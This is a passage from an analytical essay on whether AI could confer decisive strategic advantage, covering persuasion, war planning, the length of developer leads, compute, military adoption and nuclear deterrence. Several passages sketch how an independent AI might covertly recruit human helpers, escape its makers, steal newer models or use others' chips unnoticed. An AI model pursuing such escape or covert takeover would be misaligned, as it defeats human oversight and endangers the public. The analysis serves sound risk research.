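Even a small lasting effect could decide a close election, but it would fall far short of letting a foreign power choose the winner. Suppose, generously, that a 1.9-point change in agreement meant a gain of 1.9 percentage points in votes. A power that held such conversations with a fifth of the voters would add about 0.4 points to its preferred side's share. It would also have to persuade millions of people to have long conversations about politics, which participants in the experiments were paid to do.

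Weisiger doubted that any message, however well designed, could make officials, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. He added that people might resist more strongly if they suspected a message was enemy propaganda written by AI. His argument is weaker where people are unsure what their interests are. A finance minister may know that surrender is against the national interest but have no firm view on a trade agreement or a rule about computer chips, and an AI might gain a great deal from many such small decisions.

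An independent AI may need only a few helpers, but it has to recruit them without being discovered. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help and one in 100 would report the approach. To find one helper on average, the AI would have to contact 1,000 people, and about ten of them would report it. Contacting more people would make success more likely but discovery almost certain. The AI would therefore have to disguise the request as ordinary paid work or be good at choosing whom to approach, a skill these experiments did not measure.

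If both sides have equally persuasive AI, their effects may largely cancel out. Governments can also restrict persuasive AI's access to their citizens. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still give power to the companies that build and control the models, because they could decide which positions the models argue for. A country whose citizens use a rival's chatbots every day would be exposed in the same way. It could switch to its own models if they were good and its citizens were willing to use them.

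### Planning a war

Turchin expected a mildly superintelligent AI to plan strategy as skilfully as game-playing programs play games. In a game such as chess, a much better player wins nearly every time. Superior planning may be less of an advantage in war.

Weisiger's main reason is that enemies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose that an attacker can strike in the north or the south. The attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the defender has concentrated in the other sector, and 20 per cent of the time if the defender has guessed correctly. A defender who chooses by tossing a coin holds any attacker to

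0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 per cent.

Greater intelligence can't improve on this, because nobody can predict a fair coin toss by reasoning. An AI could do better by finding a third route, or by using satellites or spies to learn where the defender's forces had gone. Perfect reconnaissance would raise its chance of success to 80 per cent, so in this example better information helps more than better reasoning.

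Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived its enemies about where its main attack would come, but if they had realised this sooner and moved their forces, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. He argues that an AI might have identified the best available gamble, but that it could still have failed. He also expects an AI to have unforeseen weaknesses when an army first uses it, and a determined enemy to look for them.

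Napoleon's enemies dealt with a superior commander by avoiding him. Under the Trachenberg Plan of 1813, they retreated when he led an army in person and attacked the armies led by his marshals. He lost the campaign at Leipzig that October. An AI would be harder to avoid because a different copy could command each army, though all the copies would share any weakness the enemy discovered.

The opposing argument is that a mildly superintelligent AI could plan a war almost as well as a far more intelligent one. Once a planner has learned all it can from the limited number of past wars, greater intelligence adds little, and a modestly superhuman AI might already have reached that point. It could then gain an advantage without being vastly more intelligent than people, by observing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy and by keeping operations on every front consistent with one plan.

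Limited data make it hard to predict whether a military campaign will succeed. If 20 past campaigns resemble the one a state is planning, and half of them succeeded, the estimated chance of success is 50 per cent with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A more intelligent planner can't add to these cases, though it might learn more from the details of each. Simulation helps less in war than in games. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of its games were complete. A simulation of war depends on assumptions about how long soldiers will keep fighting and whether allies will keep their promises, and errors in those assumptions can ruin the plan.

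If this argument is correct, an AI could become an excellent planner without recursive self-improvement, but a rival with a slightly weaker AI could plan almost as well. The first state with such an AI would have an advantage over rivals that still relied on human staff, and would lose most of it when they obtained similar systems. The limit may be higher in some fields than in others. Greater intelligence might keep making an AI better at understanding and manipulating people, although this usually works slowly. It might also keep making an AI better at hacking, unless defenders make their systems secure enough that no attacker can get in.

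The advantage from speed is also limited. Weisiger accepted that an AI could coordinate swarms of drones faster than any human staff and overwhelm local defences. He thought it would greatly outmatch an unprepared army but have a smaller advantage over an advanced one, partly because less capable AI can already provide many of the benefits of speed. Supply is another limit, because ammunition can't arrive faster than trucks can carry it, however quickly decisions are made.

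A modest advantage in planning might add up over a long war. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent engagements has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of them. Good planning may therefore be worth more in supply, maintenance and thousands of small tactical choices than in one brilliant operation. But real engagements are not independent, and a long war gives the enemy time to adapt, copy the AI system or destroy the computers it runs on.

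Both sides can use AI to plan, and the defender may benefit more. An attacker usually has to coordinate movement, supply and surprise, while a defender can prepare a position in advance and use AI to watch for the attack. Weisiger argues that an attacker cannot "reason around a well-prepared defense", however intelligent it is, and would suffer heavy losses even on the best route through one. Victory on the battlefield also might not bring political control. The United States won its initial campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

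Weisiger's argument depends on the enemy knowing it is in a contest. Defenders who don't expect an attack have no reason to vary their routines, hide their forces or look for weaknesses in the attacker's AI. An independent AI might face such defenders at first, because its opponents would be its makers, who might regard it as a useful product. Superior planning could help it most early on, while it was acquiring money, computers and human helpers. The contest would become much harder for it once people recognised what it was doing.

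## How large a lead is needed and whether it could last

Most of the advantages described so far shrink once rivals obtain similar AI, so the argument's third premise is that the leader stays ahead long enough to use them. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few days might be enough, but a mildly superintelligent AI improves more slowly, and rival AIs improve during that time too.

### Thirty years, compressed

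Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that even if AI transformed the world gradually, one project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that the change would be gradual, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but disagreed with the many people who concluded that nobody would dominate such a world. They expected projects to advance together, trading and stealing technology, and coalitions to offset the strength of any front-runner.

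He began by comparing states with the world of an earlier generation. On several occasions in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years before. A state that had somehow got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could therefore have conquered them. If change runs k times faster than it did in the industrial era, the lead required falls to

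30 / k years.

That is three years if change is ten times faster, and less than four months if it is a hundred times faster.

To express how superior such a state would be, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo scale from chess. When one side is rated D points above the other, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives the stronger side a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91 per cent. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and also about 400 above the whole world of 1910. He placed the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below everyone else combined, which would have given their enemies about an 85 per cent chance of winning.

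These ratings are best read as a precise statement of Kokotajlo's opinion, because nobody can check them. A chess rating is based on many games, which isn't possible for a war that happens only once. The scale also assumes that strength can be measured by a single number. If Germany was 400 points above Poland, and Poland 400 above Luxembourg, then Germany's odds against Luxembourg were exactly 100 to 1, regardless of terrain or allies.

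### How far the history supports him

Kokotajlo's historical examples support a narrower claim than the one he made, and he wrote that he was no historian. For example, he wrote that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he meant roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones combined.

Something close to this happened in the American Civil War. On 8 March 1862, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon. The next day it fought the Union ironclad *Monitor*, and neither could sink the other. Ironclads were as superior to wooden ships as Kokotajlo suggested, but the Confederate advantage lasted one day because the Union had been building an ironclad too.

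He also argued that fighter planes could shoot down planes from 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. This was true of 1945 fighters against those of 1915. It is less obviously true now, when many air forces still rely on upgraded versions of fighters designed in the 1970s.

Conquering the world takes more than winning battles. Germany imported much of its oil in 1939. If the Germany of 1939 had fought the world of 1910, it would have had a far smaller oil industry to buy from or capture, and its tanks might have won every battle and still run out of fuel before conquering the world. The United States also failed to keep control of Afghanistan, despite a technological lead of decades.

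Colonial history is better evidence for Kokotajlo's view. He thought any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. Small countries did rule large ones with the help of better weapons, although they often had local allies too. But no country ruled everything, because several were advanced at once and held each other back. A great power with a 30-year lead would probably have won most of its wars, but none ever had such a lead over the others.

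### Published and hoarded innovations

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a project could get far ahead without making more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project either publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead, even if its rivals together produce far more.

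In an illustrative case, nine projects each make 10 innovations a year, a tenth makes 12, and no two projects make the same one. If every project publishes half of its innovations, 255 are public after five years. The leader also has 30 unpublished ones, so it can use 285, while each rival has 25 unpublished ones and can use 280. A rival gains the use of 56 more each year, so it reaches the leader's current total in about a month. If no project publishes anything, the leader has 60 after five years and each rival has 50, so a rival needs a year to reach the leader's current total.

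| Assumption | Leader can use | Each rival can use | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All publish half | 285 | 280 | About 1 month |
| All publish a tenth | 105 | 96 | 5.6 months |
| All hoard everything | 60 | 50 | 12 months |
| Only the leader hoards everything, and the rest publish half | 285 | 250 | 8.4 months |
| All publish half, but the leader makes 40 a year | 425 | 350 | About 13 months |

If a tenth of all innovations reach other projects, the lead is less than half what it would be under complete secrecy. The effect is the same whether projects publish the innovations or spies steal them. If only the leader stops publishing, it can use no more innovations than before, but each rival can use 30 fewer.

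In these examples, every project works at a constant pace. If innovations also helped a project innovate faster, as in recursive self-improvement, the gap would widen without further effort, and Kokotajlo expected this to happen quickly. Otherwise, the length of the lead depends on secrecy and on how much of the world's research the leader does itself.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument. He had confused a lead counted in innovations with a lead counted in time. A leader that has hoarded 30 innovations is three years ahead if its rivals gain 10 a year, but only 0.3 years ahead if everyone speeds up and the rivals gain 100 a year. A lead measured in time therefore shrinks as progress accelerates, unless the hoard grows just as fast.

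He explained this with two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project hoards all its ideas and each idea speeds up that project's research. Public research is like a strong wind blowing on both cars. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

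Kokotajlo's original argument assumed that a project could keep an ordinary lead of up to three years while progress became ten times faster. He later thought that doing so would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. In a comment, he wrote that his core argument now supported "something close to the opposite conclusion", because domination becomes less likely as more projects share in the progress. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for anyone who kept it.

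One commenter asked whether power should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The two measures can rank the same leads differently. In the illustration, when everyone hoards, the lead is 12 months, but the leader can use only 10 more innovations than each rival. When only the leader hoards, the lead is 8.4 months, but the leader can use 35 more. The shorter lead could well be more dangerous, because each rival then has only 25 innovations that the leader lacks, rather than 50. Nobody has shown which measure better predicts who would win a war.

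In his review, Kokotajlo thought domination was still likely in one case, where a single company did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. In the similar case in the last row of the table, a leader that makes 40 innovations a year does about 31 per cent of all the work and stays about 13 months ahead, even though everyone publishes half of their innovations. A government might reach that share by merging its country's leading laboratories.

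Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think a smaller entity such as a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government because it might take control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". That plan would depend on persuasion, and the company would need to be ahead of other lobbyists in its own capital as well as foreign laboratories.

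### Leaks, theft and coalitions

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly as technology sped up, because companies and governments would still consist of people. A shorter race gives spies less time. If serious leaks happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of getting through T years without one is

e^(−T/2).

That is 22 per cent for three years and 86 per cent for 0.3 years. Kokotajlo also noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb.

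AI is easier to steal than the atomic bomb was, because a thief who copies a finished model can run it on existing computers, whereas Soviet scientists who had the bomb's plans still had to produce plutonium. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies cannot currently prevent determined states from stealing their models. The paper cites a five-level security scale whose top level means resisting the highest-priority operations of well-equipped states. Most observers place the companies at level 2 or 3, and no fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A thief without the skill to use and improve the model will match the leader at the time of the theft but then fall behind again.

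A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by paying for ordinary access and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A leader that refuses to sell access closes off this route but loses the income. Kokotajlo thought a project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He gave the example of DeepMind, which he estimated was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

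That comparison is weaker when AI is profitable, because rivals that sell their models can spend the income on more chips. A government could pay for secrecy out of taxes, which is another reason a state is better placed than a company to keep a lead. A company could compromise by selling a weaker model and keeping its best one for itself.

Britain tried to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution at home by banning its export and the emigration of skilled workers. But Samuel Slater memorised how a cotton-spinning machine worked, sailed to America in 1789 and helped start the textile industry there. Kokotajlo considered Britain's failure unsurprising, since whole economies leak far more than a single AI project does.

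The trailing projects might also form a coalition. If the nine rivals in the illustration shared everything with each other and nothing with the leader, each could use 450 innovations after five years, against the leader's 60. In reply, Kokotajlo said he thought AI research depended on a few gifted people talking face to face, which would make it harder to share than the benefits of trade. He also argued that a successful coalition is itself a project, so it could gain a decisive advantage.

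His point about gifted people is weaker now that AI research also depends heavily on computing power for experiments. Allied governments could share chips without moving any researchers. His other reply is right by definition, but a coalition of states that fear domination might agree only on preventing it. Keeping secrets from the leader would probably be the harder problem, since each new member could leak them. Rivals that could neither copy the leader nor combine against it might resort to sabotage.

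### When no single step is decisive

Even a secure lead may be too small for dominance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. To dominate its competitors, an actor might need to reach level 30 while they are still at level 15, with no single step in between being decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no reason to take for granted what people who want to race seem to assume, that at some level AI will dominate anyone who has only the level below.

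On Kokotajlo's borrowed scale, if 15 equal steps add up to 400 Elo points, each step is worth about 27 points. A side 15 steps ahead would then have a 91 per cent chance of winning, while a side one step ahead would have only a 54 per cent chance.

A rival also needs less AI to resist the leader than the leader needs to conquer it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argued that building the means to resist domination usually takes less time than building the means to dominate. Even a great discovery takes time to produce power, and rivals can use that time to prepare. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945.

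Gradual progress in AI makes a small lead less likely to be decisive but does not rule it out, because some improvements may matter far more militarily than others. AI might improve smoothly for years and then become just good enough to track submarines that had been impossible to find. That improvement could matter more than the previous ten combined, and test scores would not show in advance when it was coming.

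### The gaps between developers in 2026

Epoch AI has measured how long each leading model stayed in first place on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

These figures understate how long a company can stay ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, but Epoch counted models rather than companies, and some models displaced an older one from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counted every increase as a change of leader, even when it was smaller than the margin of error. The comparison leaves out models that companies are using internally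 but have not released.

Countries are further apart than companies. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closer to the lead on the general index. Epoch AI reported in May that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, gives larger gaps in some areas, including 6 to 7 months for hacking and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

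The last column of the table applies Kokotajlo's formula in reverse. It gives the pace of change, compared with the industrial era, at which each gap would be equivalent to 30 years.

| Gap | Length | Pace at which it equals 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in first place after GPT-4 | About 7 weeks | About 220 times |
| Best open models behind best closed models | 4 months | 90 times |
| Chinese models behind American, average | 7 months | About 50 times |
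| GPT-4's time in first place | 352 days | About 30 times |
| Chinese models behind American, maximum | 14 months | About 26 times |

No evidence suggests that weapons and industry are changing at anything like 50 times their old pace. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but that estimate covers only AI research and is relative to the recent past. By Kokotajlo's standard, the average American lead would therefore be far too short for world conquest unless other technology also advanced much faster.

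Measuring gaps in months can also mislead about how long a lead will last. Epoch AI's lag for hacking measures how long ago the leaders had the score that open models have now, but the length of a lead depends on how long followers will take to reach the leaders' current score. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on the general index, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that pace, open models would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points, although they were only four months behind in time. Followers might gain those points faster than the leaders did, since they can learn from what worked.

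A follower can also be dangerous while it is behind. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had the highest hacking score of any open model in October 2026. Epoch AI reported that the model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A state six months ahead would still have to defend itself against an enemy with tools like this.

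An independent AI would find it especially hard to stay ahead. If it escaped, it would no longer have its makers' engineers to improve it, so its ability would stay roughly the same while their models got better. At the recent rate, a better model would appear within a couple of months, and within a year anyone might be able to download an equally capable one. The AI would have to act early, steal newer models or find a way to improve itself. Its makers could also use each new model they built to search for it.

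### Whether computing power could replace a lead

A state with no lead in models might still have many more chips than its rivals. It could use them to train better models or to run more copies of the ones it had. Epoch's estimates give little support to the idea that training with more computing power is enough to stay ahead.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
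| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

On these figures from Epoch AI, DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5 less than nine months later with about a seventh of the training computation, and nearly matched Grok 4 within five months with less than a hundredth. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", so the ratios could be well off, but only a very large error would reverse the pattern. A likely reason, cited in *Against racing to AGI*, is that extra computing and data bring diminishing returns. The leader needs a lot of both for each new advance, and followers can reach the same point with less once better methods are known.

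Chips may give a more lasting advantage when the owner uses them to run models. If two states have the same model and one has ten times the computing power, it can run ten copies for each of its rival's. It could search more software for flaws, or test more weapon designs in simulation. AISI's hacking tests suggest that a tenfold advantage would bring a real but limited gain. The extra copies would help less with work that has to wait for physical tests.

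A lead in chips is also hard to steal. A spy can copy a model in hours, but a new chip factory takes about three years to build, roughly five times the average American lead in models. A rival that stole the model but had a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies, though each would be just as capable. The rival could narrow the gap sooner by buying or renting chips abroad, unless the leader persuaded chip-making countries not to sell to it. An AI acting independently could not count on a lead in chips, since it would have to use other people's chips without their noticing.

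### Faster adoption by an army or an economy

An army gains nothing from a model until it has changed its equipment, training and plans to make use of it. These changes usually take years, so a state that makes them quickly could overtake one that had the model first. In terms of what the two armies can do in the field, the first state's lead is

lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time.

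A state that is seven months ahead in models but takes four years to adopt them will be 17 months behind a rival that takes two years.

Tanks are a well-known precedent. Britain first used them in battle in 1916, and in 1940 France and its allies had more of them than Germany did. But Germany won that year's campaign, having concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions, given them radios and trained their crews to work with aircraft.

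*Against racing to AGI* cites Ding and Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and thought it unlikely that states could quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed slowly, so AI may not be able to speed up their manufacture much in the near future. Economies also adapt slowly. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them.

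Slow adoption gives a trailing state time to obtain the same models, but it also means that having them may not be enough to catch up. A state with modern drone factories and experienced operators could keep an advantage for years after its rivals had matched its AI.

But adoption conflicts with the secrecy that a lead in models depends on. The leading project Kokotajlo describes keeps its innovations inside one organisation. An army that used them widely would have to share them with soldiers, contractors and factory managers, any of whom might leak them, and the enemy would capture equipment and study it. The more widely the leader used its AI, the more its position would resemble that of Britain, which failed to stop leaks from its economy.

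The leader could avoid much of this conflict by giving the AI only to a few secret units that already controlled powerful weapons or intelligence systems. A small team might use it to plan a missile strike, break into an enemy's command network or search satellite and sonar data for hidden forces. This approach might take months instead of years, short enough to fit within the leads of 2026, but it would limit the leader to what its existing weapons could do.

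## Nuclear retaliation as an obstacle to domination

The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is the main protection a weak state can have against a strong one. A secret unit that used AI to search for an enemy's hidden missiles would be trying to undermine that protection. The argument's fourth premise requires, among other things, that an AI or its owner can overcome it. If they can't, even a state with by far the best AI can't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up anything it values highly.

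### How a weak state stays safe

A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. This depends on how many of its weapons would survive, so states hide them, bury them or keep them moving. The United States divides its long-range weapons among silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

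James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear weapons protect weak states. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he says they changed politics by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its wealth. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. North Korea isn't a pure test of his theory, because it also has an alliance with China and could do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles.

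Fearon compares wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. Crises between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a state would lose V by conceding a dispute and C in a nuclear war. It has reason to keep bidding until the risk of war reaches about

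V / C.

Suppose each side would lose 100 units of value in a nuclear war, and the dispute is worth 5 units to the defender and 1 to the attacker. The defender will accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war and the attacker only 1 per cent, so the attacker backs down first, however large its army or economy. Real leaders can only guess at these values, which is one reason such crises are dangerous.

### Three ways to prevent retaliation

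*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) describes three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command network that carries the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the enemy launched.

Aschenbrenner claimed in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would probably be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He wrote that better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross borders unseen to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance".

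Aschenbrenner's claim depends on much more than mild superintelligence. He assumed billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the smartest human, and an economy in which robot factories multiply rapidly. His historical examples are also weak evidence that a technological lead can overcome nuclear retaliation. In the 1991 Gulf War, a technologically superior coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He also cited an Iranian attack with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would have let three through.

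### How complete a first strike must be

Suppose that a state has N warheads and that each independently has a probability s of surviving a first strike. The chance that none survives is

(1 − s)ᴺ.

If each of 200 warheads has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, two survive on average, and the chance that none survive is about 13 per cent. An attacker that wanted a 99 per cent chance of leaving none would have to reduce each warhead's chance of survival to about 1 in 20,000.

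| Warheads before the attack | Average survivors at 1% each | Chance that none survives at 1% each | Survival chance per warhead for a 99% chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 13% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 1 in 100,000 |

An attacker could try to reach this standard by aiming two weapons at every target. If the two failed independently, each warhead's chance of survival would fall from 1 per cent to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of destroying all 200 would rise to 98 per cent. But if the first weapon missed because the attacker had the location wrong, the second would miss too.

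Missile defence could also make up for an imperfect strike. If each warhead had a 1 per cent chance of surviving the strike, and the attacker could shoot down 99.5 per cent of those launched, each would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through.

These figures change if the warheads tend to survive or be destroyed together. Winter-Levy said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If all 200 are on a single submarine that has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, two warheads still survive on average, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none survives and a 1 per cent chance that the attacker faces all 200.

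A shared command network can link the fates of weapons that are thousands of kilometres apart. If c is the attacker's chance of cutting off every warhead at once, the chance of escaping retaliation becomes

c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᴺ.

If each of 200 warheads had a 1 per cent chance of surviving, a 90 per cent chance of disabling the network would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 13 per cent to 91 per cent. Hacking is so important to the argument because it could replace 200 separate tasks, each of which must almost always succeed, with one. Even then, the attacker would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of disabling the network to have a 99 per cent chance of escaping retaliation.

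States have tried to ensure that no single failure can prevent retaliation. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command network consists of more than 150 systems, and that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. An attacker that cut off the capital's communications might therefore prompt the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

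Fearon adds that disabling a network would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired the network. The attacker would also need to hide inside some of the world's best-protected networks, and AI has not shown this ability in published hacking tests.

### Fearon's case against a disarming strike

Fearon meant his argument to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence, so if he is right, a mildly superintelligent AI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. He asked what even a very capable AI would struggle to do. He thought it unproductive to imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, since no policy could protect against it.

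To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. The attack would have to work the first time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that could fail. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the plan would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Planners can add backups, but they have to know in advance which steps are likely to fail.

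Fearon also argues that nobody can test such an attack realistically. An AI that manages air traffic can learn from its results every day, but a first strike happens once, against an enemy that is trying to mislead the attacker. To be 95 per cent confident that a warhead's chance of surviving was below 1 in 20,000, an attacker would need about 60,000 realistic trials without a failure. Simulations can't replace these trials because they depend on assumptions about the enemy.

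He also argued that the defender has many countermeasures, and that a state without advanced AI could use them:

- Decoys make the attacker track and destroy many more targets.
- Physically disconnecting weapons from other networks, and using printed tables of random codes, makes them harder to hack.
- Missiles that change course unpredictably are harder to intercept.
- Submarines could move to lakes. The United States, Russia and China could use Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.
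- A state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances and bypass missile defences. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders might defeat all these measures, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among that country's five biggest problems.

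Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon. He also expects AI to help the side that is hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". According to an Insight Turkey review of his 2023 book, this would include deepfakes, false signals and tricks that fool radar.

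Fearon's argument best supports the claim that, without testing, no leader could know a strike would succeed. An untested strike might still work, and a reckless leader might try one, or a cautious leader might trust an AI's estimate too much. His point about testing also applies less to finding weapons than to destroying them. A navy can practise tracking its own submarines and follow an enemy's for years in peacetime, checking its predictions against later sightings, but it can't practise sinking them all in the same few minutes.

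### Finding submarines and trucks

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and engineers design the vessels to be quiet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they have such difficulty detecting one another. AI might find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes.

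*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing technology improve ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made a century of progress. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but the science of detection would already be fifty years ahead of the level expected when those submarines retire. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. The sensors would still have to be built and deployed, and a rival with similar AI could use it to make submarines quieter.

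An advantage at sea can last for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But Winter-Levy said the United States never came close to being able to destroy the entire Soviet arsenal in one strike.

Mobile launchers on land may be a better target for AI, because armies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can examine. Faster analysis would shrink the area to attack by giving the launchers less time to move. In half an hour, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position. If one warhead destroyed every truck within 5 kilometres, covering that circle would take at least 36 warheads. If the information were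 ten minutes old when the warheads landed, it would take at least four. Attacking 100 trucks would then take at least 400 warheads instead of 3,600, which is about twice as many as the United States has kept deployed in recent years.

The defender could simply drive its trucks faster. At 90 kilometres an hour, the minimum would rise from four warheads to nine. Netting over roads, movement under cloud and cheap decoy trucks would make the search harder still. But the defender has to know that it needs these measures. Winter-Levy warned that a rival might not notice if another state's AI became much better at analysing data the state already collected. New satellites or ocean sensors would be much easier to notice.

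### Whether AI could make the attack affordable

Pimpale disputes the conclusion that deterrence will hold. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike impractical. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from the attack from tens of millions to tens of thousands, a toll that a leader might find easier to accept.

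His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender would lose an arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win.

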